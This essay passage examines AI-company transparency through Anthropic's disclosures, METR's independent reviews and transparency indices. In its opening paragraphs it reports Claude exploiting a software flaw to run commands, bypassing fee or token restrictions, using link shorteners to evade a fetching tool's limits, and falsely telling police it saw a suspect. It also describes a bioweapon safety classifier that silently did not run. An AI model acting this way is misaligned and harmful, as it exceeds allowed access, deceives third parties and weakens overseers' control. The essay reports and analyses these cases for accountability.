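On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered the known effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

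Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House but did not name the organisations. It said they had asked not to be named and that doing so could expose weaknesses in their systems. It limited the detail it gave about each case for the same reasons. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

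The identity of at least one affected body became public within two days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks on random web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but not to submit forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it told the police that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The tip was dated 18 July. The police department's system flagged it as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

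The request for anonymity is a good reason to withhold a name, and describing an unrepaired flaw in detail could invite an attack. But an unnamed organisation cannot contradict the company's account, so readers have to trust Anthropic's word that the effects were minimal. Once the Philadelphia police could speak for themselves, they added a date and complained about the delay.

A disclosure can also go largely unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the failure in the fourth section of its August 2026 risk report, but most news coverage focused on the report's new rating for the risk of misalignment. In June, critics had objected to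 a safeguard that acted without users knowing. Users could not have detected this eleven-month failure either, because an unblocked message looked the same whether the classifier had approved it or never read it.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can sometimes check a company's statements against its internal records. The most detailed public example comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR has reviewed several of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months under its own safety policy.

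In an early review in May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but judged that Anthropic's February report did not establish this. The report relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

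In its August report, Anthropic revealed an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than its best public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a large majority of the code for Anthropic's products. Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

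METR examined this claim from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its team there, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time posts, held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used for each kind of work, test scores of unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

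METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests, from which METR calculated:

acceleration = yearly rise in the index since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9, as if the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. After weighing everything it had seen, METR settled on an overall acceleration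 of about two, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

### The public and private versions of the August report

METR could also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less certain than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

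The public sentence may have been literally true, because it concerned how much AI speeds up research, whereas METR's figure of two covers all causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. On the simplest reading, AI alone contributed 0.8 of the rise from one to two, which gives a factor of 1.8. But readers of the public version could not have learned how close Anthropic's estimate was to two, or that Anthropic thought it might be higher. Facebook's ad notices had the same fault when they gave one true reason and left out a more informative one.

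The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

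### The redactions and the evaluators' independence

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a list of what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

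Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could "accelerate other AI developers", much the same reason it gave for the hidden limits on Fable 5. The reason is plausible, since a rival could learn a great deal from knowing which techniques had worked, but withholding that information also protects Anthropic's commercial position. Anthropic decided for itself what to withhold, whereas in CK's case a court or data protection authority had to weigh trade secrets against her right to an explanation. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

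Readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see, and METR admits that this is not ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

METR meets part of the definition of an independent auditor. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the models. It disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked the person's work. But Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and partway through it cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged pressure not to criticise redactions, because doing so might lose it access to companies in future.

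Evaluators with less access have fewer conflicts of this kind. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal risk report, so they had no underlying data to expose.

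OpenAI set tighter limits when two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the Hugging Face breach. They had a few days in OpenAI's offices and could study only about a week of events, which left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. He called for dozens of people with no such relationship and as much time as they need. METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that dependence does not always stop evaluators from criticising companies, but there is no way to know how much criticism they have withheld.

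### What transparency indices measure

Transparency indices record whether companies have published particular kinds of information, based only on what is public or what developers report. They are useful for comparing companies and for finding subjects about which almost no company discloses anything.

University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, which covered 30 prominent AI agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from outside tests for 23. Leon Staufer, who led the update, said that many developers document the underlying model but say little about the agent built on it. The index has 45 fields for each agent, and 198 of the 1,350 fields,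 about 15%, had no public information. The gaps were much larger for safety information, with 64% missing for agents that browse the web and 43% for chat agents.

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, scores the developers of large models on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers also changed the indicators and added companies, so part of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. xAI scored low even though it publishes Grok's system prompts, which is unusual, because it disclosed nothing about training data, computing power or how people use the model.

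Such an index gives companies credit for what they disclose, and the researchers usually cannot check whether it is true. The hypothetical bank could score well by publishing a detailed list of its lending criteria and stating that location plays no part in its decisions. A rival that admitted to using postal districts would score no higher than the bank, and one that published nothing would score lower.

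An index can also miss what it was not designed to record. Claude Code was one of the four agents with its own system card. In March 2026, after the index's cut-off date, Anthropic added the hidden marker to the program's date line. A new count of system cards that spring would still have given Claude Code full credit, because it had a card and the marker would not have appeared among the 45 facts.
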